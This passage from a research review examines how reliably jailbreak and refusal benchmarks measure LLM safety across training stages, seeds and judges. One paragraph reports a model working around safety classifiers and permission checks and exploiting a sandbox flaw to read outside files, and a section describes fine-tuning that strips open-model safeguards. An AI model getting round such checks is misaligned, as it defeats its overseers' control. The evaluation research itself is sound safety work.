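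| Think, SFT to reinforcement learning | −1.3 | 0.46 | +1.5 | 0.3 |

With twelve comparisons, the corrected significance threshold is about 0.0042. Three changes meet it, all on AILuminate: the rise during preference training in each branch, and the overall rise from SFT to the final model in the Instruct branch. The drop from the base model to either SFT checkpoint is so large that it needs no test. None of the later changes on SORRY-Bench meets the threshold, which isn't surprising because SORRY-Bench has barely a third as many prompts as AILuminate.

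The results are clearer with SORRY-Bench's own judge. The rise during preference training in each branch and the fall during reinforcement learning in Think are all between 10 and 12 points, and each would have a p-value below 0.001, so the peak in the middle of the Think branch is probably real. With the same judge, Instruct scores 24.1% after reinforcement learning, barely below its 24.9% after preference training. This is consistent with the AILuminate result that the branch lost some safety after SFT and didn't regain it.

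A paired test would again be more sensitive. For the final Think and Instruct models on SORRY-Bench, the paired test in the paper gives a p-value of 0.009, while the unpaired test gives 0.02. Neighboring stages of one branch probably agree on even more prompts than those two models, so pairing might bring the p-values of some borderline changes in the table under the threshold.

But repeating the test also changes the scores. The team ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint twice, always taking the most likely token, and got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench and 4.8% and 5.4% on AILuminate. Only 63% of the SORRY-Bench answers and 55% of the AILuminate answers were identical across the two runs, although this method should in principle reproduce every answer exactly. The second SORRY-Bench score equals the final Instruct model's 3.9%, so the SFT checkpoint's small lead on that benchmark is not evidence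 of a real difference. On AILuminate, the gap between 5.4% and 9.8% is still far too large to be due to chance.

A smaller test in the same paper shows that a single run can mislead. It compared a 3-billion-parameter model with a further-trained version on 200 prompts, choosing the most likely token at each step. The further-trained version's rate of unsafe responses was 3.0 points higher than the original's in one run and 5.5 points lower in another with the same recorded settings. With eight sampled responses per prompt, the difference was 0.2 points. The two runs probably differed because of rounding in the hardware's arithmetic, which can depend on which prompts the computer processes together. Rounding can change one token, which can then change the rest of the response.

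Sampling settings also affect the scores. The Instruct SFT checkpoint scored between 5.2% and 6.4% on AILuminate at temperatures up to 1.0 (higher values make the choice of tokens more random), but 14.1% at 1.3. That is well above the 9.8% that the final Instruct model scored when it always chose the most likely token. Comparing stages is useful only if they are all tested with the same settings.

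### The worst checkpoint depends on the judge

Haiku was a stricter judge than the two other models, labeling about 23% of a shared set of responses unsafe, compared with 16% for a GPT model and 11% for Claude Opus. In 134 of the 246 disagreements the team examined, only Haiku chose "unsafe", often for borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful subject. There were no human labels to show which judge was most accurate.

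A strict judge would do little harm if it raised every score by the same amount. Latif and colleagues report rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98 between judges across checkpoints, so the judges mostly put them in the same order. But they also give the rates for three individual checkpoints, in percent:

| Checkpoint | Haiku | GPT | Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Zero, general | 67 | 31 | 21 |
| RL-Zero, mathematics | 46 | 41 | 20 |
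| Base | 50 | 33 | 28 |

The worst checkpoint differs by judge. General-purpose reinforcement learning made the base model considerably less safe according to Haiku, but somewhat safer according to Opus. These rates come from a different judging procedure than the main audit's and don't match its figures. Opus declined to grade some answers about weapons and other sensitive subjects, and the team left those out, which may have lowered Opus's rates.

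High rank correlations are easy to get when some checkpoints are at 4% and others at 50%. They don't guarantee agreement about the top of the list, which alone determines the worst-checkpoint score. One would want human labels on a sample of the responses to check a claim such as "the general RL-Zero model is less safe than its base".

### Why released stages cannot isolate a cause

The OLMo checkpoints can't establish that preference training or learning to reason makes models less safe. The developers changed the data and the training objective together at every stage, so the rise after DPO could come from the method, the particular comparisons they used, or both. Each stage also has only one run, and another seed might have produced a smaller rise or none.

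The Think and Instruct branches also differ in their data, their objectives and how they produce an answer. This last difference can affect ASR even when the weights are the same. Latif and colleagues tested this on Qwen3, a family of models whose users can switch the reasoning step on or off. With reasoning on, ASR rose at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.2 points on prompts that the model answered in both modes. (The 1.7-point increase was for the largest model and had a p-value of 0.0535.) The gaps of 3.7 and 5.6 points between the final OLMo models are within that range, so some or all of the difference could come from writing out the reasoning at test time rather than from differences in the weights.

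The ASRs for Think also cover only the final answer, so they miss harmful content in the reasoning, which users of an open model can usually read. When the team counted a Qwen3 response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was unsafe, turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate by 5.2 to 13.4 points.

The team also prompted the base model in a plain completion format but used chat templates for the later stages. This difference in format may explain part of the drop from 39.0% to 3.0%, though surely not most of it.

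The RL-Zero models come closer to a controlled comparison, because all five began from the same weights and each had one kind of training. Their ASRs on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% after training on instruction following to 55.7% after general training. Readers can evidently learn very little about a model's safety from the label "after reinforcement learning" unless the developer also describes the training data and rewards. However, the data and rewards changed together in this comparison, and there was only one run for each kind of training.

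### When another company adds a stage

Weibo's VibeThinker-3B is a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-3B. Latif and colleagues sampled eight responses from each model to each of 200 harmful prompts and had Claude Opus 4.8 judge the complete output. It judged 10.5% of the Qwen model's responses unsafe, compared with 15.4% of VibeThinker's.

The team then added a training stage intended to restore safety. At each step, its method makes 30 slightly altered copies of the model, scores their responses, and moves the weights toward the copies that did better, while pulling them back toward their starting values. After this stage the unsafe rate was 9.9%, and accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Across the three organizations' training, the unsafe rate rose by about five points and then fell by about as much, and the version Weibo released had the highest rate.

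The last figure may be too low. The same Opus model scored responses during training and in the final test, so the tested model had been trained to satisfy that judge. The team had also tried earlier versions on the same 200 prompts, although it used separate validation prompts to choose the checkpoint.

In the larger audit, whether the unsafe rate rises or falls from Qwen to VibeThinker depends on how missing answers are counted. VibeThinker often failed to finish its reasoning and gave no final answer. On AILuminate it answered 765 of 1,200 prompts, and 140 of those answers were unsafe. Its unsafe rate is 18.3% as a share of answers, above the Qwen model's 15.5%, but 11.7% as a share of prompts, below Qwen's rate. An unfinished response is not a refusal, and the model might have complied if allowed to write for longer. Readers need the number of missing answers at each stage to interpret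 either percentage.

### Safety data introduced during pretraining

Developers can also work on safety during pretraining, before there is an assistant to test. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied when safety data entered the training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. As a controlled experiment on a small model, it is less informative about commercial pipelines than the OLMo audit, but it can provide better evidence about causes.

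The researchers rewrote harmful web pages to explain why the material was dangerous, and turned the most harmful pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses. In one version of the experiment, they also inserted a tag into harmful text. They introduced these data at the start of pretraining, after 20% of the 600 billion tokens, or after 60%, and the model saw only text rated as safe before that point. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

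The team tested each model after pretraining, after instruction tuning with some safety examples, and after further fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics. With ordinary sampling, the models that got the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest at the end of pretraining, and a similar pattern held after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe base model, possibly because it had never learned to recognize harmful content.

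After fine-tuning on mathematics, an earlier start looked better, but the paper is inconsistent about how early. The abstract recommends starting after 20% to 60% of pretraining, the discussion of the results after fine-tuning favors 20%, and the corresponding chart's caption favors 0% or 20%. In any of these versions, a developer who tested only the base model might choose the 60% start and learn later that it held up less well when a customer fine-tuned the model.

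The way the model generates text also changed the ranking. A method called SafeBeam uses the tags to follow ten possible continuations at once and discard the half that seem most likely to lead to the harmful-content tag. With SafeBeam, using safety data from the start gave the lowest ASR at all three stages. However, the models with a 20% or 60% start were better at resisting attacks with specially optimized strings of text under SafeBeam.

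Using safety data from the start did not obviously reduce ability. The model trained this way averaged 37.2% accuracy on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1% for the 20%, 60% and safe-only models. Under ordinary sampling, it also complied with slightly more harmless requests than the models given safety data later, but under SafeBeam it complied with fewer.

The three tests can rank the four recipes at each stage, but they can't show how much a single model's safety changed between pretraining and instruction tuning. Sam and colleagues gave the base models harmful passages to complete and the instruction-tuned models requests from four other benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench. A model's ASR could therefore change between the two stages even if its tendencies didn't.

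An earlier start also means more safety data in total, so timing and quantity changed together. The team responds that more data didn't consistently produce safer models, which is a fair argument that quantity alone can't explain the results. The charts show a spread over five "seeds", but the appendix describes averages over five sampled responses, which suggests that each recipe was pretrained only once. That is understandable at 600 billion tokens per run, but small differences between the recipes could still be due to chance.

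### What Anthropic discloses about its snapshots

Nobody outside the developer can repeat the OLMo audit on a closed model. When Latif and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 through its public interface, 211 of the 1,200 AILuminate prompts got an empty answer or a block from the provider, and the team counted all of them as safe. Leaving them out raised the ASR from 2.5% to 3.0%. The team also had no record of the exact model version they had tested. The public depends on what developers choose to disclose about the training stages of such models.

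According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company takes snapshots of a model at various points in training and also keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The card's results come from the final snapshots unless a section specifies otherwise, so the default is a final-checkpoint score rather than an average or maximum across stages. Anthropic published a card for version 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences in the part that describes training, so the default has probably stayed the same.

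The card's wording implies that the final snapshot is also the released one, since Anthropic describes the results as coming from the final snapshots of the two named products. But customers don't all get the same behavior from those weights, because Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards. Mythos, which only vetted users can access directly, has looser safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic chose which of the two to test based on each evaluation's purpose, and states the choice in each section.

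In Anthropic's standard refusal tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It did better with the safety instructions that Anthropic's own chat site adds to every conversation. A business that uses the model without those instructions may therefore get worse behavior than someone who uses the chat site, even though the weights are identical.

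For some dangerous capabilities, Anthropic tested a version of the model that it doesn't sell. In an evaluation of automated influence campaigns, the helpful-only variant scored within the range for the company's second tier of concern about harmful manipulation, though Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people. A refusal test should be run on the model that people will use, but a capability test measures what someone could do if the safeguards failed, and a model that refuses to take part would make the danger look smaller than it is. Testing the least restricted version is similar to reporting a maximum, but over variants of the model instead of stages of its training.

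Mythos 5.1 was in use before its public release. Anthropic reports that, while monitoring internal use, it saw the model work around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in rare cases. It also reports that an outside testing partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low severity. The final snapshot's refusal scores are a reliable guide for these early users only if they had that snapshot.

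Under its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic has outside evaluators test different iterations of a model, for example with and without harmlessness training, and uses their findings in its risk assessments and launch decisions. Anthropic also uses the framework to meet its obligations under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Comparing versions with and without harmlessness training could show how much that training contributes to refusals, which is close to what the OLMo audit measured from the outside. The comparison would not by itself reveal a peak in the middle of training, because evaluators would need the intermediate snapshots to see one.

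The confidence intervals that NIST asks for in its draft guide would show how precisely a developer has measured the final snapshot, but not how earlier snapshots scored. An Instruct model with 117 unsafe answers to 1,200 prompts has an ASR of 9.8%, with an interval from about 8% to 12%. Readers couldn't tell from that interval that the ASR was 4.8% two stages earlier.

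## Repeated training runs: how much safety changes with the seed

The audit of OLMo 3 had only one run of each training stage to test. Other researchers have trained the same model several times, and some found differences of about one percentage point between runs while others found differences of dozens of points. These studies mostly measured different things, because a training run has several sources of randomness and a seed controls only some of them.

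### Where the randomness comes from

Pretraining starts from random weights and uses its data in a random order, and a single seed usually sets both. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training start from an existing model, so their seed mainly sets the order of the examples. With LoRA, it also sets the starting values of the added matrices. Some teams draw a fresh sample of training data for every run, which is a bigger change than reordering the same data.

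The hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order each time, and rounding then makes the sums differ slightly. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started several pretraining runs of a 1-billion-parameter model with the same initial weights, seed, code and settings. After one update, the weights of two runs differed by a few millionths of their overall size, and after 100 updates by about 2%. The team also repeated a full pretraining run that another group had released. The copy ended up 94% as far from the original as a run with a different seed did. Publishing the seed therefore doesn't let anyone recreate a pretraining run.

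*The Instability of Safety* (2025) documents that sampling responses at random can also make a model switch between refusing and complying. But that is noise in the test, and a team can measure it by testing one checkpoint repeatedly.

### Splitting the variance

A team that has tested several stages with several seeds can estimate how much each source contributes. The usual model writes the measured ASR at stage i with seed j as a sum:

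y(i, j) = μ + stage(i) + seed(j) + interaction(i, j) + error(i, j).

Here μ is the overall mean. The seed term makes a whole run more or less safe at every stage alike, while the interaction makes a run better or worse at one particular stage. The error is the measurement noise from a limited number of prompts and responses. If the terms are independent, their variances add up:

total variance = σ²(stage) + σ²(seed) + σ²(stage × seed) + σ²(measurement).

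The invented example from earlier has ASRs of 4%, 38%, 9% and 5% with one seed and 6%, 12%, 7% and 5% with the other. The stage averages are 5%, 25%, 8% and 5%, and the seed averages are 14% and 7.5%. If seeds and stages had purely additive effects, every score could be calculated from these averages. The first seed would have scored 28.25% at the second stage, but it scored 38%. Squaring the differences between the actual and calculated scores, adding up all eight squares and dividing by the three degrees of freedom gives a leftover variance of 85.8.

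The leftover variance, 85.8, also inflates the variance of the seed and stage averages, so we subtract it when estimating each component. The seed averages have a variance of 21.1 and each covers four cells, so the seed component is (4 × 21.1 − 85.8)/4. This is slightly below zero, so by convention it counts as zero. The stage averages have a variance of 92.25 and each covers two cells, so the stage component is (2 × 92.25 − 85.8)/2, or 49.3. With 100 prompts per cell, the sampling variance p(1 − p)/n averages 8.5 squared points, and subtracting it from the leftover variance gives the interaction component.

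| Component | Variance | Standard deviation, points |
|---|---|---|
| Stage | 49.3 | 7.0 |
| Seed, same shift at every stage | 0 | 0 |
| Seed, different at each stage | 77.4 | 8.8 |
| Measurement | 8.5 | 2.9 |

Two seeds are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the example shows why the interaction between seed and stage needs its own term. The first seed's average is almost twice the second's, yet the general seed effect is estimated as zero because nearly all of the difference is at the second stage. Reporting only the spread of the seed averages would hide this.

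Statistical software usually fits the same structure as a mixed model. It treats the stages as fixed, since the team tested all the stages it cares about, and the seeds as random draws from a population of possible runs. The model can be fitted even when some cells are missing, which is common because few teams repeat every ordering with every seed. A hierarchical model for counts suits safety data better. It treats the number of harmful responses in each cell as binomial and puts the stage and seed effects on the log-odds of a harmful response, so it can't predict an ASR below zero and doesn't treat a score of 0 out of 240 as perfectly precise.

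Bach's team reported standard deviations that probably pool four stages with three seeds, which would prevent readers from separating the variation between seeds from the variation between stages.

### Three seeds and the size of the spread

With k runs and normally distributed scores, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from

s√((k − 1)/χ²(high)) to s√((k − 1)/χ²(low)),

where s is the measured standard deviation and the two χ² values are the 97.5th and 2.5th percentiles of a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. The table gives the limits as multiples of s.

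| Seeds | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 | 31.9 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.76 | 1.5 |

If a team measures a standard deviation of 2 points across three seeds, the true value is probably between 1 and 13 points. With three seeds, the measured standard deviation is less than half the true value 22% of the time, which makes training look steadier than it is.

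*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) reports large differences between seeds in models trained to reason in Greek. The paper measures accuracy rather than safety, but the problem is the same. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had spent weeks building new training sets to raise a disappointing score before they retrained one configuration with different seeds. Three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, which is larger than any of the effects they had been trying to interpret. The standard deviation is 4.4 points, with an interval from 2.3 to about 28. They calculated that they would need about 11 seeds per configuration to confirm their largest effect (6.3 points) and about 40 to confirm one half that size, and they didn't have the resources for either.

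The interval assumes a bell-shaped distribution, which doesn't fit these three runs well. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspected that about one run in three goes wrong. The low-scoring run failed to give its answer in the requested format 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. A team that trains three runs has a 30% chance of seeing none go wrong if the true rate is one in three, and a 73% chance if it is one in ten.

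Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tested eight combinations of model and training method with three seeds each, and found ASR standard deviations of 0.5 to 2.5 points. If the true standard deviation is the same in all eight, pooling them shows that it is at most about 3.8 points. That assumption is a bit generous, since some of the methods had ASRs near 1%, which left little room to vary.

Three seeds can also be enough to establish a large difference between two recipes, though not the size of the spread. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) trained copies of one partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter model on a final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount it had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text, and another got text about harmful requests, with unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All copies then went through identical SFT and DPO, with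 three seeds.

After SFT, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 points in the web-text copy (standard deviation 0.8) and by 24.0 points in the other (standard deviation 0.1). The 8.2-point difference has a paired standard deviation of 0.9 across seeds, which gives a 95% interval of about 6 to 10 points even with so few runs. The effect of the difference in late pretraining hardly showed after SFT but was obvious after DPO, where it was much larger than the effect of the seed.

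### Five seeds and 150 checkpoints

Fraser and colleagues set out in 2025 to compare ways of protecting models during fine-tuning, but first checked whether they could measure safety consistently. They used LoRA to fine-tune Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Dolly and on an equal-sized subset of Alpaca. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds for five epochs (passes over the data) and saved a checkpoint after every epoch, for a total of 100. Another 50 checkpoints came from training the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions.

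Every checkpoint was tested on the 440 SORRY-Bench prompts. The seed made the most difference for Llama after four epochs on Dolly, which fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the harmful requests. That is a gap of about 40 prompts between models whose training differed only in the seed.

Some of the nine-point span may come from sampling rather than training, because the responses were drawn at a temperature of 0.7. With 440 prompts, sampling gives each score a standard error of at most 2.0 points at this ASR, and five scores with that error would typically span 4.6 points. In any single configuration, sampling alone would produce a nine-point span about 1% of the time. But this was the largest span among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at this temperature, and the probability that sampling would produce at least one that large is up to about 20%. Fraser and colleagues also tested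 the models at a temperature of zero, where they attribute any remaining variation to the seed, so those results are better for isolating the seed's effect.

They also tested single models five times each. Repeated scores varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the original ones. Some of this difference could come from the binomial standard error, which is largest at an ASR of 50%. On 440 prompts, it is 1.4 points at an ASR of 10% and 2.4 points at 50%. A fine-tuned model may also have more borderline prompts, which it refuses only some of the time.

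The main conclusion didn't depend on the seed, since fine-tuning on the original Dolly and Alpaca answers made both models considerably more harmful with every seed. Averaged over five seeds, the Llama models were also more harmful at the higher temperature, but the ranges overlapped so much that a team using a single seed might have concluded the opposite.

Cost is the obvious reason teams don't repeat runs more often. Fraser and colleagues paid OpenAI about $38 to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini once on Dolly and $17 to fine-tune it once on their Alpaca subset, which has fewer tokens. They compared several fine-tuned GPT models only for Alpaca.

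### Repeating the pretraining run

Few researchers can afford to repeat pretraining, so most studies of seeds start from one base model. Chang and colleagues instead used models that another project, DataDecide, had already pretrained. DataDecide offers 25 data recipes (ways of choosing and filtering pretraining text), each with three 1-billion-parameter models that differ only in the seed. Chang and colleagues gave all 75 models the same safety training, SFT followed by DPO, with two seeds each, which produced 150 models. During safety training, the seed sets only the order of the examples.

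Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a classifier labeled each response as a refusal or non-refusal. The share of non-refusals is similar to an attack success rate, but it also counts harmless evasions. The classifier also missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which a check against human labels lowered to 27.8%.

To find out whether two models fail on the same prompts, the team correlated their non-refusal rates prompt by prompt. With only 20 responses per prompt, even two identical models wouldn't correlate perfectly, so the team applied a standard correction:

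corrected correlation = r/√(ρ(a) × ρ(b)),

where r is the measured correlation and each ρ is the correlation a model would have with a repeat test of itself.

| What the two models share | Corrected correlation | Best attack template is the same |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 | 67% of pairs |
| The data recipe, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 | 27% of pairs |
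| Neither | 0.779 | not reported |

Changing the order of the safety data had almost no effect on which prompts worked. Repeating the pretraining had a large effect, and changing the pretraining data as well increased it only slightly. This pattern held in all 25 recipes, for smaller models and, in one recipe, with different safety data. Reusing the original pretraining seed made the results only slightly more consistent. Models built on pretraining runs repeated with the same seed correlated at 0.844, compared with 0.814 for different seeds of that recipe and 0.985 for models that shared a pretraining run.

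Attack results from a single model can be misleading. When one attack template beat another by 10 to 20 points on one model, the order reversed in 25% of cases on a model from another pretraining run, and in 2% of cases on a model from the same run. Results for whole groups of prompts transferred better. The most successful tenth of prompts on one model were only about 7% less successful on a model from another run of the same recipe.

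Chang and colleagues attributed 49% of the variance in the models' average vulnerability to the data recipe (95% interval 12% to 70%), 32% to the base model within a recipe (16% to 59%) and 19% to the post-training seed (11% to 37%). The two models built on each base model differ only in their post-training seed, so half the average squared difference between them estimates the variance due to that seed. The variance between base models with the same recipe, minus the seed's contribution, gives the base model's share, and the remaining variance between recipes gives the recipe's share. The intervals are so wide that the base model could matter more than the recipe.

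One model's score has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's average. The averages of different recipes have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, so comparing two recipes with one model each gave the wrong order 23% of the time. Averaging the scores from three base models, each post-trained once, lowers the standard error to 1.99 points.

If the 32-to-19 split also holds for these uncorrected scores, the pretraining run contributes a standard deviation of about 2.7 points and the post-training seed about 2.1. With b base models and s post-training seeds on each, the standard error is

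√(2.7²/b + 2.1²/(b × s)).

Three post-training seeds on one base model would give about 3.0 points, and adding more seeds could not bring that below 2.7. Extra post-training runs are therefore a poor substitute for extra base models when the claim is about pretraining data. But variation between pretraining runs is irrelevant to someone fine-tuning a single released model.

### The same average, different failures

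Two models with the same ASR can fail on completely different prompts. If each complies with 24 of 240 requests, their average ASR is 10% whether they comply with the same 24 requests or with two sets that don't overlap. In the second case, 48 requests succeed on at least one of the models.

In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured how much results change with the seed for RoBERTa-large, an older and smaller language model, on ordinary language tasks. They trained it with five seeds per task. On yes-or-no questions about short texts, its accuracy was about 85% and varied by only 0.24 points. Yet any two of the models disagreed on an average of 5.2% of the questions. About one in six of a model's mistakes were on questions that a model trained with another seed got right.

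Differences between seeds on single prompts tend to cancel out in the average. A new seed makes some requests more likely to succeed and others less likely. If these changes are independent and typically 20 points in size, they shift the average over n prompts by about 20/√n points, or less than 1 point for 440 prompts. The average moves much only if most prompts change in the same direction.

This also explains why the post-training seed looks unimportant in one of Chang and colleagues' results and fairly important in the other. A uniform shift doesn't affect a correlation. If one model complies 5 points more often than another on every prompt, their compliance rates correlate perfectly even though their averages differ.

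A developer who needs only the average can get a stable number even if the individual failures vary a lot between training runs. A developer who wants to collect successful attacks on one checkpoint, train against them and apply the fix to a newly pretrained model can be less confident. In Chang and colleagues' data, of the prompts that worked at least nine times in ten on one model, 75% were as reliable on another model from the same pretraining run, and 61% were as reliable on a model from a different run of the same recipe.

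### When a new seed breaks a defense

In 2024, two research groups published methods meant to preserve the safeguards of open models even if someone tried to remove them by fine-tuning. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated the original tests on the released models five times each, with different seeds. The published figures fell within the range they found, so the original reports were accurate but incomplete. In most of the settings they repeated, the worst of the five runs removed most or all of the protection. The code for one of the methods had turned off data shuffling, so every repetition would have given the same favorable result.

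Other small changes had similar effects, including different training software, slightly different settings and, for an early version of one model, a different prompt format. The study covers only two defenses, and it concludes that claims of durable safeguards are hard to test, not that such safeguards are impossible.

An attacker can train several times and keep the best result, so an average over seeds is the wrong summary here. If a single run breaks the defense with probability q, the probability that at least one of k runs breaks it is 1 − (1 − q)^k. For example, if a defense withstands 80% of runs, an attacker who trains five times has a 67% chance of breaking it at least once.

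Qi and colleagues raised the same objection to averages over attack settings. One defense had a good mean result against 28 kinds of fine-tuning, but only two of the 28 used LoRA, which was known to defeat that defense.

They called for researchers to repeat experiments with different seeds, and later studies have done so unevenly. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), which proposes another defense against harmful fine-tuning, compares two independent runs of its default configuration. The harm score before the attack was 24 in one run and 32 in the other, and the refusal rate after the attack was 20% and 40%. Several of the differences between methods in its main table are about as large. But the test had only ten prompts, so the gap in refusals amounts to two responses. Random sampling of the responses may also explain part of the gap, and two runs can't show how much comes from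 training.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026), a benchmark of emergent misalignment, covers 104 combinations of model and dataset with one fine-tuning seed each. It gives the computing required as the reason for using a single seed, and states that its uncertainty estimates don't capture the full variation between training runs. Using one seed is defensible for finding patterns across many models, since chance variation in single runs partly averages out, but it is a weak basis for any claim about one model and one dataset.

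### Why the estimates differ so much

The table lists the main results on repeated training. The last column doesn't show the same statistic in every row, so only rough comparisons make sense.

| Study | What changed between runs | What the study measured | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruellan and Benavides-Prado | Fine-tuning seed | ASR on 240 requests | Standard deviation 0.5 to 2.5 points |
| Lu and colleagues | SFT and DPO seed | Refusals lost during DPO | Standard deviation 0.1 to 1.5 points |
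| Fraser and colleagues | Fine-tuning seed, plus sampling | Requests fulfilled, of 440 | Range of up to 9 points over five seeds |
| Chang and colleagues | Pretraining and post-training seeds | Average non-refusal rate | Standard error of 3.44 points for one model |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy in Greek | Standard deviation 4.4 points |

The safety results agree better than they seem to. The nine-point range over five runs was the largest the team found, and it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points, some of which is sampling noise. Chang and colleagues' figures imply 2.1 points for the post-training seed, in line with the first two rows. For the average ASR of one model after ordinary fine-tuning, a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points seems a reasonable first guess, although all of these models are small and most of the estimates come from three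 seeds.

The variation between seeds is small next to the differences of 30 points or more between task orders in the sequential experiments, but not next to the gaps that many papers report between methods. With a standard deviation of 2 points and one run per method, two equally good methods will differ by more than 5.5 points about one time in twenty.

Some of the variation between studies comes from their different ASR levels, because the same change in the odds moves an ASR near 1% much less than one near 50%. Models that refuse almost everything therefore look much more stable across seeds than heavily damaged ones, even if the seed changes the odds equally for both.

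The effects are much larger when a behavior is close to all or nothing. Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, trained a web agent to correct its own typical mistakes. For one mistake, which involved clicking a particular filter, five runs of the same training had success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. No run was close to the mean of 53%. An earlier draft of the paper had concluded from failed single runs that training could not fix this mistake, a claim the team retracted. They attribute the spread to the original model almost never choosing the right click, so training had to build the behavior from nearly nothing, which worked in some runs and failed in others.

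Sahu and Pandey also split the variance, by training with eight seeds on each of three batches of data. For the hardest task, the choice of batch accounted for 48% of the variance and the training seed for only 10%. That 10% covers only the effect a seed has on all three batches alike, and there is little reason to expect the same seed number to give good results with every batch. A further 34% was variation between single runs, which in this design includes both hardware effects and interactions between seed and batch. Anyone who retrains on the same data would face both the seed variance and this run-to-run variance, about 45% of the total.

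This was not a safety test, and refusals may behave differently. Cao's team did find a few combinations of model and dataset in which the seed alone determined whether harmful compliance rose by 10 points. The work on safety basins suggests that refusals can collapse abruptly once the weights move far enough. If so, a model near that threshold could be safe with one seed and unsafe with the next, while models far from it would hardly vary.

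A worst-checkpoint score is most sensitive to the interaction between stage and seed, but the studies in the table contain little direct evidence on that interaction. Most report the spread across seeds at one point in training, or the spread in the change between two points. Fraser and colleagues come closest, because they tested five seeds after every epoch, but they trained repeatedly on one dataset and not on a sequence of different tasks.

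## What jailbreak benchmarks can and cannot detect

Retraining a model with a new seed typically moves its attack success rate (ASR) by 1 to 3 points. If two checkpoints really differ by that much, a single run of a standard jailbreak benchmark will usually miss the difference. Larger benchmarks reduce this problem, but they can't correct for a judge that makes different mistakes on different checkpoints.

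### The smallest difference a test can find

Suppose a team tests two checkpoints on n prompts each. The first has a true ASR of 10%, and the team wants to know how much higher the second's must be for the test to detect the difference. The team accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that meets both conditions.

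If the true ASRs are p₁ and p₂, the measured difference has a standard error of

SE = √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/n).

At the 5% level, the team reports a difference when the measured gap is more than 1.96 standard errors. A true gap of exactly that size would come out too small in half of all tests, so the power would be only 50%. To reach 80%, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which gives

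minimum detectable difference = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.80 × SE.

The standard error depends on p₂, which the team is trying to find, so the team starts with a guess and repeats the calculation. With 240 prompts and a first guess of 10% for p₂, the standard error is 2.7 points, and the smallest difference the team could count on noticing is 7.7 points. Using 17.7% for p₂ raises that difference to 8.8 points, and further rounds settle at 8.9. The second checkpoint would therefore have to give about 45 harmful responses, compared with 24 for the first, before the team could count on noticing.

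The table repeats this for benchmarks of several sizes, including JailbreakBench, a list of 100 harmful requests. The last column is for a prompt-by-prompt comparison, which the next subsection explains.

| Prompts | Benchmark of this size | Detectable rise from 10%, in points | The same, with paired prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | A common AdvBench subset | 22.0 | 15.3 |
| 100 | JailbreakBench | 14.7 | 10.1 |
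| 240 | HarmBench test prompts without copyright | 8.9 | 6.1 |
| 440 | SORRY-Bench | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 520 | AdvBench | 5.8 | 4.0 |
| 1,200 | AILuminate, public prompts | 3.7 | 2.6 |

Jailbreak test sets as small as 50 prompts are not unusual. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 37 jailbreak papers and found that seven used a 50-prompt subset of AdvBench.

Halving the smallest detectable difference takes roughly four times as many prompts. To detect a rise in ASR from 10% to 13%, a team would need about 1,770 prompts per checkpoint. The smallest detectable rise also depends on the starting ASR. With 240 prompts, it is 12.6 points from a starting ASR of 50% and 5.4 points from 2%, so an ASR that starts at 2% has to more than triple before the team can detect the change.

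A result that isn't statistically significant may be weak evidence about whether safety changed. In the OLMo 3 audit, the Instruct model's 2.3-point rise on SORRY-Bench during preference training wasn't significant. An unpaired test on 436 prompts would detect a true rise of that size only about 40% of the time.

Correcting for the 24 comparisons in the sequential experiments makes detection even harder, because the stricter threshold raises the smallest detectable increase on 240 prompts from 8.9 to 13.1 points.

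### Comparing checkpoints prompt by prompt

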